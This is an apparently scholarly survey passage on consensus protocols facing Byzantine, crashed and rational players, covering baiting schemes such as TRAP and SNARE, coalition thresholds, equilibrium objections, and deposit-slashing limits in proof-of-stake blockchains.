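A Byzantine player counts as three units because it can stay silent like a crashed player, which counts as two, or lie like a rational one, which counts as one. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli had already found this relation in their 2021 paper on crash faults, where Lemma 4.1 states that a consensus protocol that tolerates s Byzantine players also tolerates s rational players together with s crashes. Formally, an s-immune protocol is (s,s)-crash-robust.

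For the proof, let r be the smallest number of players whose participation is enough for a decision. All s Byzantine players may stay silent, so r ≤ n − s. They may also divide the n − s correct players into groups A and B and lie to both. This causes a disagreement if |A| + s ≥ r and |B| + s ≥ r, and such groups exist whenever n + s ≥ 2r. Since the protocol tolerates s Byzantine players, n + s < 2r.

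Now suppose that s players are rational and s others crash. The remaining n − s players are enough for a decision, and the rational ones take part, so the protocol terminates. The coalition has its best chance of causing a disagreement if the crashing players first send messages to A but not to B. It then needs

|A| + 2s ≥ r and |B| + s ≥ r.

A and B together contain n − 2s correct players, so adding the inequalities gives n + s ≥ 2r. This contradicts n + s < 2r, so the coalition cannot succeed.

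The result also holds for protocols with several quorum sizes, although the proof assumes that a single number r describes the protocol. Suppose s rational players could cause a disagreement by some time T while s others crash. Now consider a run in which those others don't crash, but every message they send after the point where they crashed in the first run arrives later than T. No other player can tell the two runs apart before T, so the correct players disagree again. Only s players deviate from the protocol in this second run, which contradicts the assumption that it preserves agreement against any s Byzantine players.

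The paper extends the lemma in both directions. The table shows each result with a ten-player example. Every combination in the examples counts for nine units, except the two Byzantine players from Lemma 4.4, who count for six.

| Result | Protocol that tolerates | Leads to tolerance of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 4.1 | s Byzantine | s rational, s crashes | 3 Byzantine → 3 rational, 3 crashes |
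| Theorem 4.2 | k rational, t Byzantine | k + t rational, t crashes | 3 rational, 2 Byzantine → 5 rational, 2 crashes |
| Theorem 4.3 | c crashes, t Byzantine | t rational, c + t crashes | 3 crashes, 1 Byzantine → 1 rational, 4 crashes |
| Lemma 4.4 | k rational, t crashes | the smaller of k and t, Byzantine | 5 rational, 2 crashes → 2 Byzantine |
| Theorem 4.5 | k rational, t crashes, k ≥ t | k − t rational, t Byzantine | 5 rational, 2 crashes → 3 rational, 2 Byzantine |
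| Theorem 4.7 | k rational, t crashes, t ≥ k | t − k crashes, k Byzantine | 1 rational, 4 crashes → 3 crashes, 1 Byzantine |

The protocol stays the same in Lemma 4.1 and Theorems 4.2 and 4.3. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove only the lemma and omit the theorems' proofs, which they describe as analogous.

Counting votes is not always enough to prove Theorem 4.2. A (k,t)-robust protocol may rely on rewards, as TRAP does, so a coalition might be able to cause a disagreement but prefer not to. Most of the missing argument follows from the definition of robustness. Suppose k + t rational players could all gain by deviating together. If t of them are counted as Byzantine and behave the same way, the other k still gain, which (k,t)-robustness forbids. A full proof for protocols with rewards would also have to show that the rewards still work after t further players crash.

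### From crashes back to Byzantine faults

The results in the opposite direction modify a protocol that tolerates rational players and crashes so that it tolerates Byzantine players. Lemma 4.4 assumes that players can sign messages and that the original protocol has no baiting strategy. Its proof lists six things a Byzantine player might do.

| Byzantine behaviour | Why it does no harm |
|---|---|
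| Equivocate to cause a disagreement | Rational players would have done so if it could succeed |
| Stop replying | The original protocol tolerates crashes |
| Reply to only some players | Correct players forward every new signed message |
| Send badly formatted messages | Correct players ignore them, so the effect is the same as silence |
| Equivocate to prevent termination | Forwarded messages expose the sender, and correct players then ignore it |
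| Equivocate to force an empty decision | Correct players start another round instead of accepting it |

If baiting is the only reason rational players avoid causing disagreement, because somebody might betray them for a reward, then their restraint does not show that Byzantine players would fail to cause disagreement.

The list of modifications is not exhaustive. If a protocol lets any player start a new turn under a higher number, as Paxos does, a Byzantine player could keep starting new turns before anyone finishes the current one. None of the modifications would stop it, because its messages would be well formatted, identical for all recipients, and consistent with one another. A rational player would not do this because it wants a decision, so a protocol that tolerates rational players can still have this problem. The construction therefore needs further safeguards for some protocols,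 such as a fixed order of leaders.

The lemma is still true, because it claims only that a suitable protocol exists. If m is the smaller of k and t, then 3m ≤ k + 2t < n, so m is below n/3, and protocols that tolerate fewer than n/3 Byzantine players were already known. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli make this point, so the lemma provides a way to convert protocols but no new threshold.

The paper omits the proofs of Theorems 4.5 and 4.7 as analogous to that of Lemma 4.4, so the gap in its list carries over to both. Here too, other protocols can achieve the results stated in the theorems. The combination in Theorem 4.5 uses (k − t) + 3t units, and the one in Theorem 4.7 uses 2(t − k) + 3k. Both sums equal k + 2t, so Basilic can handle either combination.

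For protocols that do use baiting, Theorem 4.6 reaches the same conclusion as Theorem 4.5 if the modified protocol also has a baiting strategy that works against k − t rational and t Byzantine players, and consensus still succeeds when players use it. The theorem assumes that such a strategy exists, which is the hardest part to establish, since a reward that makes one coalition member betray the others may have no effect on a Byzantine player.

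### Coalitions that create more than two branches

A coalition below the bound cannot cause a disagreement. Above the bound, larger coalitions can do more damage because they may be able to divide the correct players into more than two groups. In a blockchain, each group then continues its own branch of the ledger, and the coalition can spend the same coins once on every branch.

Suppose that C colluding players want to create a branches and each decision needs h votes. Each group of correct players needs at least h − C members, and there are n − C correct players to divide. The coalition therefore needs a(h − C) ≤ n − C. Solving for C gives the smallest coalition that can do it:

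C = ⌈(ah − n)/(a − 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With h = n − t and a = 2, this is 2(n − t) − n = n − 2t, the coalition size from the impossibility proof.

With ten players and quorums of seven, four colluding players can create two branches. Five can also create only two, because each branch needs two of the five correct players. With six, the coalition needs only one more vote for each decision, so each of the four correct players can end up on a separate branch.

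For quorums of two-thirds, the thresholds for two, three and four branches are about n/3, n/2 and 5n/9. *STAKE* (2026), a paper on colluding majorities, gives the same formula for this quorum size. The formula assumes that the coalition can keep the groups apart long enough, which may be hard in practice. For *ZLB*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli simulated coalitions just below 5n/9 that tried to maintain three branches. With realistic delays between the groups, the coalitions barely managed a single disagreement, and larger systems were harder to split. But when delays reached ten seconds, an attack on 100 players produced up to 52 conflicting proposals.

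The formula can also be too optimistic, because it covers only one turn of voting. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh describe an attack that spans two turns. The smallest version has six players and requires five votes for a decision. The formula gives a minimum coalition of four, but two players are enough. In turn 1, all six players vote for v, but because of delays only one correct player sees five votes and decides v. In turn 2, the two colluding players switch to w. The other three correct players have not seen a decision, and if the rules let them switch too, w also gets five votes.

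Locks with certificates prevent this attack. If a decision for v requires five players to have locked v, at least three of them are correct and will refuse to vote for w. That leaves at most three votes for w, from one correct player and the two colluders.

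## Rewarding a player who exposes a coalition

The impossibility theorem of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli does not apply to protocols with a baiting strategy, which rewards coalition members for betraying the others. Police similarly sometimes offer a gang member a reward or a shorter sentence for helping to arrest the rest.

### Punishment and baiting

Baiting is a special kind of punishment. Let K be a group of up to k rational players who deviate together, T a group of up to t faulty players, and P a group of more than t punishers, with no player in two groups. A joint plan ρ for the punishers is a **(k,t)-punishment strategy** if

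uᵢ(T→τ, s) > uᵢ(T→τ, K→φ, P→ρ, s) for every i in K,

for all such groups, every behaviour τ of the faulty players, every plan φ of the deviators and every scheduler s. In words, once P carries out the punishment, every deviator is worse off than if the whole group K had obeyed.

In a baiting strategy, at least m of the punishers come from the coalition itself, where m is between 1 and k. Write K∖P for the coalition members who stay loyal. A joint plan η is a **(k,t,m)-baiting strategy** if it is a punishment strategy against up to k − m loyal members and also satisfies

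uᵢ(T→τ, K∖P→φ, P→η, s) ≥ uᵢ(T→τ, K∖P→φ, P→θ, s) for every i in P,

for every alternative plan θ. The betrayers must therefore do at least as well by betraying the coalition as by any other plan, including rejoining it. The inequality allows a tie, so a designer who wants to be sure of betrayal sets the reward slightly higher.

A baiting strategy is strong if a coalition of only rational players gets no more in total by betraying than by obeying. Otherwise, players could stage a plot, have one member report it and share the reward. A baiting strategy is effective if the players still reach consensus when somebody uses it. The theorem requires neither property. It shows that a protocol beyond the bound needs a baiting strategy, but having one does not guarantee that the protocol works.

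### How many members must defect

Suppose m of the k coalition members defect and support neither side. The remaining k − m still vote on both sides, so each side needs n − t − (k − m) correct players to complete a quorum. Only n − k players are correct, so the disagreement fails if

2(n − t − k + m) > n − k, which simplifies to m > (k + 2t − n)/2.

This is the number that Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli give. It assumes that defectors withhold their votes from both sides. If they simply start acting as correct players, slow messages can leave some of them on one side and some on the other. The coalition can then use their votes as it uses those of the correct players. The two sides can draw on n − k + m players, so the disagreement fails only if

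2(n − t − k + m) > n − k + m, which simplifies to m > k + 2t − n.

The difference arises because a loyal coalition member gives one vote to each side. A member who withdraws removes both votes, while one who starts obeying the protocol removes only one, because it still votes on the side whose messages it receives.

With ten players, t = 4 and k = 4, a quorum has six members and six players are correct. The table compares the votes the two sides need from outside the remaining coalition with the votes available.

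| Members who defect | Votes needed | Available if defectors support neither side | Available if defectors act as correct players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Two defectors are enough if they withhold their votes, but three are needed if they act as correct players. A protocol that relies on baiting should therefore have defectors withhold their votes until they can expose the rest of the coalition.

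### A coalition of one

When one rational player can split the system alone, as server 3 can, k and m are both 1. There are no loyal members to punish, so only the second condition matters, which requires that server 3 get at least as much from the baiting strategy as from causing a disagreement. The theorem's exception then amounts to rewarding server 3 with at least g, its utility from a disagreement.

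Suppose, as before, that the rational operator values agreement at 1 and disagreement at 10. The system could pay operators an extra 9 whenever they reach agreement. The other servers cannot identify the rational operator, so the system would have to pay all three, a total of 27 per decision. Agreement would then be worth as much as disagreement, but the model assumes that disagreement is worth more.

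The system could instead pay only an operator who confesses to signing conflicting messages. A strategy with this reward cannot be strong, because the operator would get at least 10 by cheating and confessing but only 1 by obeying. In a larger coalition, the members who lose their deposits can pay for the reward, but a lone player has no accomplices, so somebody else must pay.

Baiting therefore does little to help the protocols that a single rational player can split, which are those with an odd number n of players that tolerate (n − 1)/2 crashes.

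### How TRAP works

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli designed a consensus protocol around baiting for Byzantine faults under partial synchrony. They called the protocol Huntsman in 2021 and renamed it TRAP in 2022. Let t₀ be the largest whole number below n/3. TRAP tolerates t₀ Byzantine players when nobody is rational, and its quorums have n − t₀ members. The rational and Byzantine players may all collude. If they cause a disagreement, they gain a prize G, which the k rational players split equally because the Byzantine players give up their share.

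Suppose there are ten players, so t₀ = 3 and a quorum has seven members. Players 1 to 6 are correct, players 7 and 8 are rational, and players 9 and 10 are Byzantine.

Every player first pays a deposit L. The players then run an accountable consensus protocol, in which any disagreement leaves enough conflicting signatures to identify at least t₀ + 1 culprits. In TRAP, this protocol's result is provisional. If the four colluders send signed votes for v to players 1, 2 and 3, and signed votes for w to players 4, 5 and 6, each group counts seven votes for its value and the two groups provisionally decide differently.

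Next, each player commits to a message by encrypting it and sending it by reliable broadcast. The message is normally a hash, a short fingerprint of the player's provisional decision. A player who has caught others cheating can instead submit a proof of fraud, which consists of conflicting messages signed by the same players. After receiving n − t₀ commitments, each player broadcasts a list of them. Once it has n − t₀ lists, it publishes the key to its own commitment. A provisional decision becomes final when n − t₀ of the revealed hashes match it.

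Player 7 can now betray the coalition. Each side has only three correct players and needs all four colluders to reach seven. If player 7 withholds its commitment, both sides stay at six. Meanwhile, player 7 collects signed votes from both sides, which prove that all four colluders cheated. It commits to this proof in encrypted form, waits for the correct players to list the commitment and then publishes the key.

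The correct players now ignore the four colluders. The remaining six run consensus again and randomly choose a winner from those who submitted valid proofs in time. The winner receives a reward of R = t₀L, and the other exposed players lose their deposits. A fixed rule then selects v or w, or merges them if the application allows it.

The encryption hides player 7's betrayal from its accomplices until it publishes the key, because an encrypted proof looks like an encrypted hash. A claim to the reward counts only if at least t₀ + 1 players listed the commitment, and by the time player 7 publishes the key, it is too late for anyone else to get a new commitment onto enough lists. Without this rule, the Byzantine players could discourage betrayal by threatening to claim the reward as soon as player 7 did.

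### When betrayal pays

If m members betray the coalition, each has a 1/m chance of winning R and otherwise loses L. Since R = t₀L, the average gain is (t₀ − m + 1)L/m. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli require this to exceed G/k, a member's share of the prize, which gives

L > mG / (k(t₀ − m + 1)).

In the ten-player example, m = 1 is enough to stop the disagreement, so the deposit must exceed G/6. If the prize is $600,000, each rational player would get $300,000 from a disagreement, and each deposit must be above $100,000. With deposits of $110,000, the reward is $330,000. The table shows player 7's average gain or loss.

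| | Player 8 stays loyal | Player 8 betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Player 7 stays loyal | $300,000 | −$110,000 |
| Player 7 betrays | $330,000 | $110,000 |

Player 7 does better by betraying, no matter what player 8 does, and the same is true of player 8. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, even though both would be better off if they both stayed silent.

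The two rational players can also make money by joining a plot that they intend to betray. If both betray it, one gains $330,000 and the other loses $110,000, so together they gain $220,000 at the expense of the Byzantine players. Both therefore gain on average by deviating, which violates the inequality for (k,t)-robustness if it is taken literally. TRAP instead meets the looser standard of Aiyer and colleagues, which lets rational players deviate as long as the service keeps its guarantees.

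A purely rational coalition cannot profit in this way. A coalition needs at least four members to cause a provisional disagreement among ten players, so if one member wins three deposits, at least three others lose one each. The baiting strategy is therefore strong. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli add that Byzantine players may not want to start a plot that only transfers their deposits to rational players.

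TRAP's guarantee holds if

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

The second term requires the coalition to be smaller than half of all players, and the first lowers the limit further when many members are Byzantine. With 100 players, TRAP tolerates 49 rational players if none is Byzantine, 26 if 20 are Byzantine, and 6 if 30 are Byzantine. The paper's example of seven generals, two of them Byzantine and one bribed, falls just outside the condition, because 3/2 + 6 = 7.5, which is more than 7.

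The designer does not know k and t in advance, so the paper also gives a deposit of slightly more than G/t₀, meant to cover every permitted combination of the two. With 100 players, each deposit is about 3% of the prize, and the deposits total roughly three times the prize.

### Whether TRAP restores the crash bound

TRAP uses the exception for baiting. With ten players, it tolerates three crashes if everyone else is correct, or four colluding rational players if nobody is faulty. Since 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, Lemma 3.1 rules out this pair of guarantees for any protocol without a baiting strategy.

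Crash-robustness requires more, because the protocol must withstand the crashes and the coalition at the same time. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli apply their conversion theorem to TRAP and conclude that it tolerates k + t rational players together with t crashes whenever k and t satisfy TRAP's condition. But that condition implies

(k + t) + 2t = k + 3t < n,

so all these combinations lie below the impossibility threshold. Protocols with signed certificates can achieve them without deposits or rewards. TRAP therefore does not show that baiting can make a protocol crash-robust beyond the bound.

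TRAP is also hard to extend to such cases because of how it settles disputes. After the players exclude all k members of an exposed coalition, n − k players remain, and t of them may have crashed. Under partial synchrony, the remaining players can reach consensus again only if n − k > 2t, or equivalently n > k + 2t, which is the condition that baiting was supposed to make unnecessary. A protocol that works beyond this bound would have to settle the dispute without a new consensus among the remaining players, or keep some of the exposed players in the vote.

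### Larger quorums and one more round

In *SNARE*, a work in progress from March 2026, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh adapt TRAP to systems with n = 5f + 1 players, where f is the number of Byzantine players the system must tolerate and a quorum has 4f + 1 members. These systems tolerate fewer Byzantine players than usual, about 20% instead of 33%. In return, any two quorums share at least

2(4f + 1) − (5f + 1) = 3f + 1

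players, about 60% of the total.

Protocols of this kind do not automatically benefit from the larger overlap, because a coalition of f + 1 can spread its attack over several turns. This is how two of the six players in the earlier example caused a disagreement. SNARE treats the results of these turns as provisional and adds one more round. In that round, every player broadcasts a hash of its provisional decision and the certificate that supports it. A value becomes final once 4f + 1 hashes match.

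The extra round happens only once per decision, so a coalition cannot spread its votes over several turns. The coalition needs 3f + 1 members to complete two quorums for different values. With 101 players and f = 20, a coalition of 60 or fewer is too small to do this, whatever its motives. This part of SNARE needs no deposits and adds one message delay, during which the next turn can begin.

The 60% limit is the bound n > k + 2t in another form. With n = 5f + 1 and t = f, that bound gives k ≤ 3f. SNARE relies on larger quorums for coalitions up to this size and needs baiting only above it.

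The proof for the extra round is incomplete. It considers only values that gather 4f + 1 matching hashes, but the published algorithm also lets a player who sees two conflicting certificates choose between them by a fixed rule. In the six-player example, three correct players could make w final with the two colluders' support before the fourth correct player's message arrives. The fourth player sees the conflict and applies the rule. If it selects v, the correct players disagree. The rule must therefore always select a value that others may already have made final, and Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh do not prove that it does.

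### Baiting beyond 60%

For coalitions above 3f, SNARE uses TRAP's deposits, encrypted commitments and rewards. With 101 players, a disagreement exposes at least 61 colluders. The other 40 players then choose who gets the reward. This works only if fewer than a third of them (at most 13) belong to the coalition. The largest tolerable coalition therefore has 74 members (61 + 13), about 73% of the players.

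The deposits can be small because at least 3f of them pay for a single reward. Suppose each block is worth $10 million to a successful coalition.

| Coalition | Rational members | Betrayers needed | Deposit per player | Total deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | 3 | about $11,500 | about $1.2 million |
| 74 | 54 | 7 | about $48,000 | about $4.8 million |

Both coalitions include 20 Byzantine players. The larger one can create three branches of the ledger, which doubles the prize, but the deposit per player is still below 0.5% of $10 million.

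Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh also argue that baiting is necessary above 60%. They prove that for any fixed penalty, a large enough prize makes a disagreement worthwhile. But the proof does not rule out a penalty that grows with the prize, as their own deposits do.

Baiting requires a much smaller deposit, however. In a coalition of 61 with 41 rational members, each rational member expects 1/41 of the prize, or about 2.4%. A penalty would have to be roughly that large to deter a rational member, even if the system could still collect the money after a disagreement. With baiting, a deposit of about 0.04% is enough.

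The number of players who choose the winner sets the 73% limit. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh suggest paying a fixed reward to every valid betrayer, so that nobody has to choose a winner. They estimate that this would raise the limit to almost 80%, with deposits roughly 7 to 15 times as high, and leave the details to future work.

### Whether TRAP's limit can rise to 5n/9

SNARE also revises the original TRAP. One reason TRAP required the coalition to be smaller than n/2 was to keep colluders from claiming the reward after they learned of a betrayal. TRAP's proof allowed colluders to support late claims with their own lists of commitments. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh add a rule that ignores lists from players already caught signing conflicting messages. The remaining colluders are then too few to make a late claim valid.

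A genuine betrayer can still get its claim onto enough lists, because the coalition itself delivers the betrayer's commitment to the correct players. The coalition needs its members' commitments to complete a quorum on each side, and it cannot tell which of the encrypted commitments contains a proof of fraud.

Without the old restriction, the choice of a winner again limits the size of the coalition. In a system of n = 3f + 1 players, the disagreement exposes at least f + 1 colluders and leaves up to 2f players, of whom fewer than a third must belong to the coalition. This allows a coalition of about f + 2f/3 = 5f/3 players, or 5n/9. With 100 players, the largest allowed coalition rises from 49 to 55.

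However, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's original proof uses the n/2 limit a second time, to show that if one correct player settles the dispute through the reward procedure, no other correct player can finalize its provisional decision without that procedure. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh do not replace this step, so the extension to 5n/9 needs a further argument.

### When nobody wants to betray first

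Srivastava and Gujar object in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* that a protocol with baiting can have two equilibria, one in which enough members betray the coalition and one in which nobody does. If it takes two or more betrayers to stop the disagreement, a member who betrays alone gives up its share of the prize without stopping it.

Suppose TRAP runs with 19 players, six of them rational and three Byzantine. This satisfies TRAP's condition, since 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t) are both 18. A quorum has 13 members, and stopping a disagreement takes two betrayers. Let the prize be $900,000 and each deposit $80,000, so the reward is $480,000. The table shows the average gain or loss for a rational member, assuming betrayers receive no share of the prize.

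| Other rational members who betray | This member stays loyal | This member betrays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | −$80,000 | about $107,000 |
| 5 | −$80,000 | about $13,000 |

A member does better to stay loyal if nobody else betrays the coalition, and to betray it if at least one other member does. Everyone staying loyal and everyone betraying are therefore both Nash equilibria. Each rational member gets $150,000 if all stay loyal, compared with about $13,000 if all six betray.

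Srivastava and Gujar expect rational players to choose the equilibrium with the higher payoff. They call this equilibrium a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an equilibrium that attracts players' attention. The main text relies on repeated rounds, in which colluders abandon the coalition for good if anyone betrays it. The proof in the appendix needs only one round, because a lone betrayer already loses its share.

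Their theorem states that the equilibrium with a disagreement exists when k > 2 + t₀ − t. For n = 3t₀ + 1, this condition holds exactly when one betrayer cannot stop the disagreement. The objection therefore does not apply to the ten-player example, where one betrayer is enough. Nineteen is the smallest number of players for which TRAP's own condition allows a coalition that takes two betrayers to stop.

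Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli describe betrayal as the better choice whatever the others do, but their proof assumes that m − 1 others also betray. This assumes nothing about the others when m = 1, but for larger m the proof shows only that betrayal is better for a player who expects enough others to betray.

Staying loyal is a Nash equilibrium, but two members who defect together would each gain $200,000 on average, compared with $150,000 for staying loyal. The equilibrium is therefore not 2-resilient, so it fails the stricter test that TRAP applies to consensus protocols. Still, each of the two would have to trust the other to defect, and every additional betrayer would reduce their expected reward.

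Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh do not cite or answer the objection, but they claim less than the earlier paper. They say that betrayal is the best response once m − 1 others betray. With 101 players, SNARE needs no betrayers against coalitions of up to 60 members and one against coalitions of 61 or 62. Against coalitions of 63 or more, it needs at least two, so the objection applies.

In the conference version of *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*, Srivastava and Gujar argue that a protocol should count as secure only if it has no insecure equilibrium. Their protocol, pRFT, does not rely on coalition members betraying each other. Players first reach a tentative decision, then exchange the signed messages that support it and look for players who signed conflicting ones. If they find more than t₀, they reject the decision and confiscate those players' deposits.

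The limits of pRFT, t₀ < n/4 and k + t < n/2, give

(k + t) + 2t₀ < n/2 + n/2 = n.

The coalition is therefore too small to fill the overlap between two quorums of n − t₀ players. It cannot cause a disagreement, so pRFT does not rely on anyone to betray the coalition. Like SNARE below 60%, pRFT avoids the problem of two equilibria by staying within the bound, and it offers no alternative to baiting against larger coalitions.

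## Whether deposits and rewards can be enforced

TRAP and SNARE assume that the system can take a cheater's deposit and that the designer knows how much a cheater can gain from a disagreement. Suppose server 3's operator has deposited $100,000 and expects to gain $50,000 by making servers 1 and 2 reach conflicting decisions. The deposit deters the operator only if the system still holds it when servers 1 and 2 discover the conflict, and only if $50,000 is the most the operator can gain.

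Research on these two conditions concerns proof-of-stake blockchains. Their operators, called validators, deposit coins (their stake) for the right to vote on blocks. Slashing means confiscating the stake of a validator who has provably broken the protocol. The faulty validators in this research are Byzantine, but some of the proofs only require them to stay silent, so those proofs also apply to crashes.

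### Withdrawing before anyone notices

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when slashing can make an attack costly for the attackers without harming anyone else. Every disagreement must produce proof against some of the culprits. The honest validators must receive that proof before the culprits withdraw their stake, and must then agree on a new ledger state in which the stake is gone. Accountable protocols like the one inside TRAP supply the proof, but under partial synchrony it may arrive after the culprits have withdrawn their stake.

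The argument adds one step to the comparison of three runs. Server 3 again deals separately with servers 1 and 2, whose messages to each other are slow, and they decide v and w respectively. Server 3 then asks each of them to approve the withdrawal of its deposit. Both approve, because each has seen only correct behaviour from server 3, and a protocol that tolerates a crash has to keep processing valid requests while one server is not responding. By the time servers 1 and 2 compare their decisions, server 3 has withdrawn its deposit, so it can no longer be confiscated.

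A fixed waiting period does not solve the problem. Suppose the protocol processes requests within ten seconds and holds each deposit for another week. A network split that lasts slightly longer than a week defeats this scheme, and partial synchrony allows splits of any finite length. Server 1 cannot simply wait until it hears from server 2, because server 2 may have crashed permanently, and an honest server 3 would then never get its deposit back.

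By Theorem 4.2 of Budish and colleagues, a protocol that keeps working when Byzantine validators hold a share ρ of the stake cannot guarantee that a coalition with a share of 1 − 2ρ loses anything for causing a disagreement. The proof also works for crashes, because the Byzantine validators only stay silent in the runs that force the two sides to decide. With n equal players and t crashes, ρ is t/n and the coalition needs n − 2t members, which is also the size of the smallest coalition that can cause a disagreement. Therefore, if a crash-tolerant system itself holds the deposits and returns them after a fixed time, any coalition that can split the system can get its deposits back first.

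Locking deposits forever would avoid the theorem, but it would also remove most of the penalty. If a player can never get its deposit back, it loses only the future income from taking part when the others confiscate the deposit.

### What a known delay bound makes possible

The escape depends on a split that outlasts the waiting period. Budish and colleagues therefore use two delay bounds. One, Δ, covers normal operation and might be a second. The other, Δ*, covers the worst case and might be a day or a week, long enough for the people who run the machines to contact one another by other means. Blocks can become final at a speed that depends on Δ, while withdrawals wait for longer than Δ*. Ethereum, a large proof-of-stake blockchain, has a long withdrawal delay for the same reason.

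With a known Δ*, slashing can work against any coalition that holds less than two-thirds of the stake. The honest validators can confiscate at least one-third of all stake after a disagreement. An attacker with half of the stake would lose two-thirds of its holding, and one with 60% would lose about 56%.

The protocol that achieves this adds a third stage of voting. Ordinary protocols of this type have two, which lets attackers hold back the votes that complete a certificate and publish them only after withdrawing. The third stage ensures that the proof reaches every honest validator in time. To settle the dispute afterwards, Budish and colleagues use a version of Dolev and Strong's synchronous broadcast, with each round lasting Δ*, because ordinary consensus among the remaining validators would run into the same 5/9 limit as in TRAP.

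A known delay bound is not enough to enforce penalties if the protocol must keep working however many honest validators are offline. A coalition with half of the resources can then build its own history in private and publish it later. Someone who joins after that cannot tell which half was honest, so a rule that punished the attackers would punish the honest half if the roles were reversed. According to Budish and colleagues, this justifies Ethereum's penalties for inactive validators.

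The positive result is harder to transfer to crash-tolerant systems than the impossibility result. It applies to protocols that tolerate Byzantine players with up to a third of the stake, and whose certificates need votes from two-thirds of the stake. A system of 2t + 1 players that tolerates t crashes needs only t + 1 votes, so a bare majority could complete certificates without any correct player. Slashing would therefore fail against a smaller coalition than it does in the Byzantine protocols.

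### Replacing one correct validator

*CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about early withdrawal to a mixture of Byzantine and rational validators. In its model, rational validators maximise their income, and the protocol decides repeatedly by collecting certificates of votes. Clients, the people who pay and receive coins, do not follow the voting and accept a block if it comes with a sufficient certificate.

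Theorem 3.1 states that under partial synchrony no such protocol is secure if the number of Byzantine validators, t, is at least half the number of correct ones. With k rational validators, n − k − t are correct, so the condition is n − k − t ≤ 2t, or

k + 3t ≥ n.

As in the crash case, the coalition can then fill the overlap between two quorums of n − t votes. The rational members spend their coins once on each side and withdraw their stake before the network settles. They lose nothing, so any gain makes this worthwhile.

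Corollary 3.2 applies the theorem to a protocol with n = 3t + 1, the smallest number of validators that can tolerate t Byzantine ones. Replacing a single correct validator with a rational one makes the protocol insecure. With four validators, for example, one Byzantine and one rational validator can form a quorum of three with either of the two correct ones.

| | Crash faults | Byzantine faults |
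|---|---|---|
| Smallest system that tolerates t faults | 2t + 1 | 3t + 1 |
| Votes needed for a decision | t + 1 | 2t + 1 |
| Smallest overlap between two quorums | 1 | t + 1 |
| Players who fill the overlap in the attack | 1 rational | t Byzantine and 1 rational |
| Combinations that fail | k + 2t ≥ n | k + 3t ≥ n |

Both systems depend on one correct player in the overlap, and both fail when that player becomes rational. The crash-tolerant system is more fragile because its rational player can attack alone, even if no other player fails. In the Byzantine system, the rational player needs help from all t Byzantine players.

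Corollary 3.2 is also more carefully limited than the corresponding claim by Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, which fails for four players and one crash. The corollary's condition on t holds only when n = 3t + 1. Five validators, like four, can tolerate only one Byzantine validator, but the corollary does not cover five, and k + 3t ≥ 5 then requires two rational validators.

### When the gain has no limit

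With fewer Byzantine validators, a rational validator can attack only with the help of other rational ones, and the protocol can offer them a reward for betraying each other. TRAP works in this range, since its condition n > 3k/2 + 3t excludes every case with k + 3t ≥ n. But TRAP makes a single decision and assumes a fixed prize, while a blockchain keeps making decisions, so a coalition can spend coins twice in block after block as long as the network is split.

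Theorem 3.3 of Avarikioti and colleagues shows that baiting can fail when the coalition can complete two conflicting certificates and nothing limits its gains. If each validator deposits D and a certificate needs q votes, there is a run in which each rational member of the coalition double-spends more than qD. This is worth more than keeping its own deposit and collecting a reward from the others' deposits.

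In the earlier TRAP example, ten players each deposited $110,000, a decision needed seven votes, and a player could win $330,000 by betraying the coalition. If each rational member can spend the same $770,000 on both sides of the split, it is still $660,000 ahead after losing its deposit, so it does better to stay loyal. A larger deposit does not help, because the designer has to choose it in advance and the coalition can then spend more.

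In the proof, any of three sources can make the gain unlimited: coins that rational validators hold outside their deposits, bribes from dishonest clients, or validators' rewards for taking part. In the last case, the validators double-spend all their coins, earn new ones while the split continues, and double-spend those too.

The theorem shows that a designer cannot choose a safe deposit without a limit on what a coalition can win. It does not show that baiting fails on every blockchain, because no real currency has an unlimited supply. SNARE also depends on such a limit for coalitions above 60%, since Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh assign a fixed value to each additional branch of the ledger. Its guarantee for smaller coalitions is unaffected, because they cannot complete two conflicting quorums however much they could win.

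This result applies to crashes almost unchanged. If no player is Byzantine and a certificate needs n − t votes because t players may crash, the condition in Theorem 3.3 becomes k + 2t ≥ n. The crash impossibility result exempts protocols with a baiting strategy, but this exemption does not help protocols that use certificates and make repeated decisions unless something limits the gains.

A designer who expects fewer Byzantine validators can instead require more votes, as Malkhi and colleagues do. The protocol then needs neither deposits nor a known delay bound.

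### Capping what a coalition can win

CoBRA, a protocol by Avarikioti and colleagues, assumes a known bound Δ* and limits the gain directly. It adds a finality rule to an existing protocol with n = 3t + 1 validators. A validator treats a block as final once it has known the block for Δ* without seeing a conflicting one. It finalises newer blocks only up to a total value of D, the deposit of one validator.

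The cap has to account for coalitions that create many branches. Suppose three of ten validators are Byzantine, three are rational and four are correct. A certificate needs seven votes, so the Byzantine and rational validators can collude to create a separate branch with each correct validator. Each of the four branches finalises at most D before the correct validators discover the conflict. One branch would have existed anyway, so the coalition spends at most 3D more than it owns. Even if the Byzantine members give up their share, each rational member gains at most D, the same amount it loses through slashing. This is enough to deter rational validators because the model assumes they deviate only for a strictly higher income.

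Withdrawals take longer than 2Δ* because a correct validator that finalises a block at time 0 might not learn of a conflicting block until almost 2Δ*. The coalition might get another correct validator to finalise the conflicting block just before Δ*, and news of the conflict can take another Δ* to reach the first validator.

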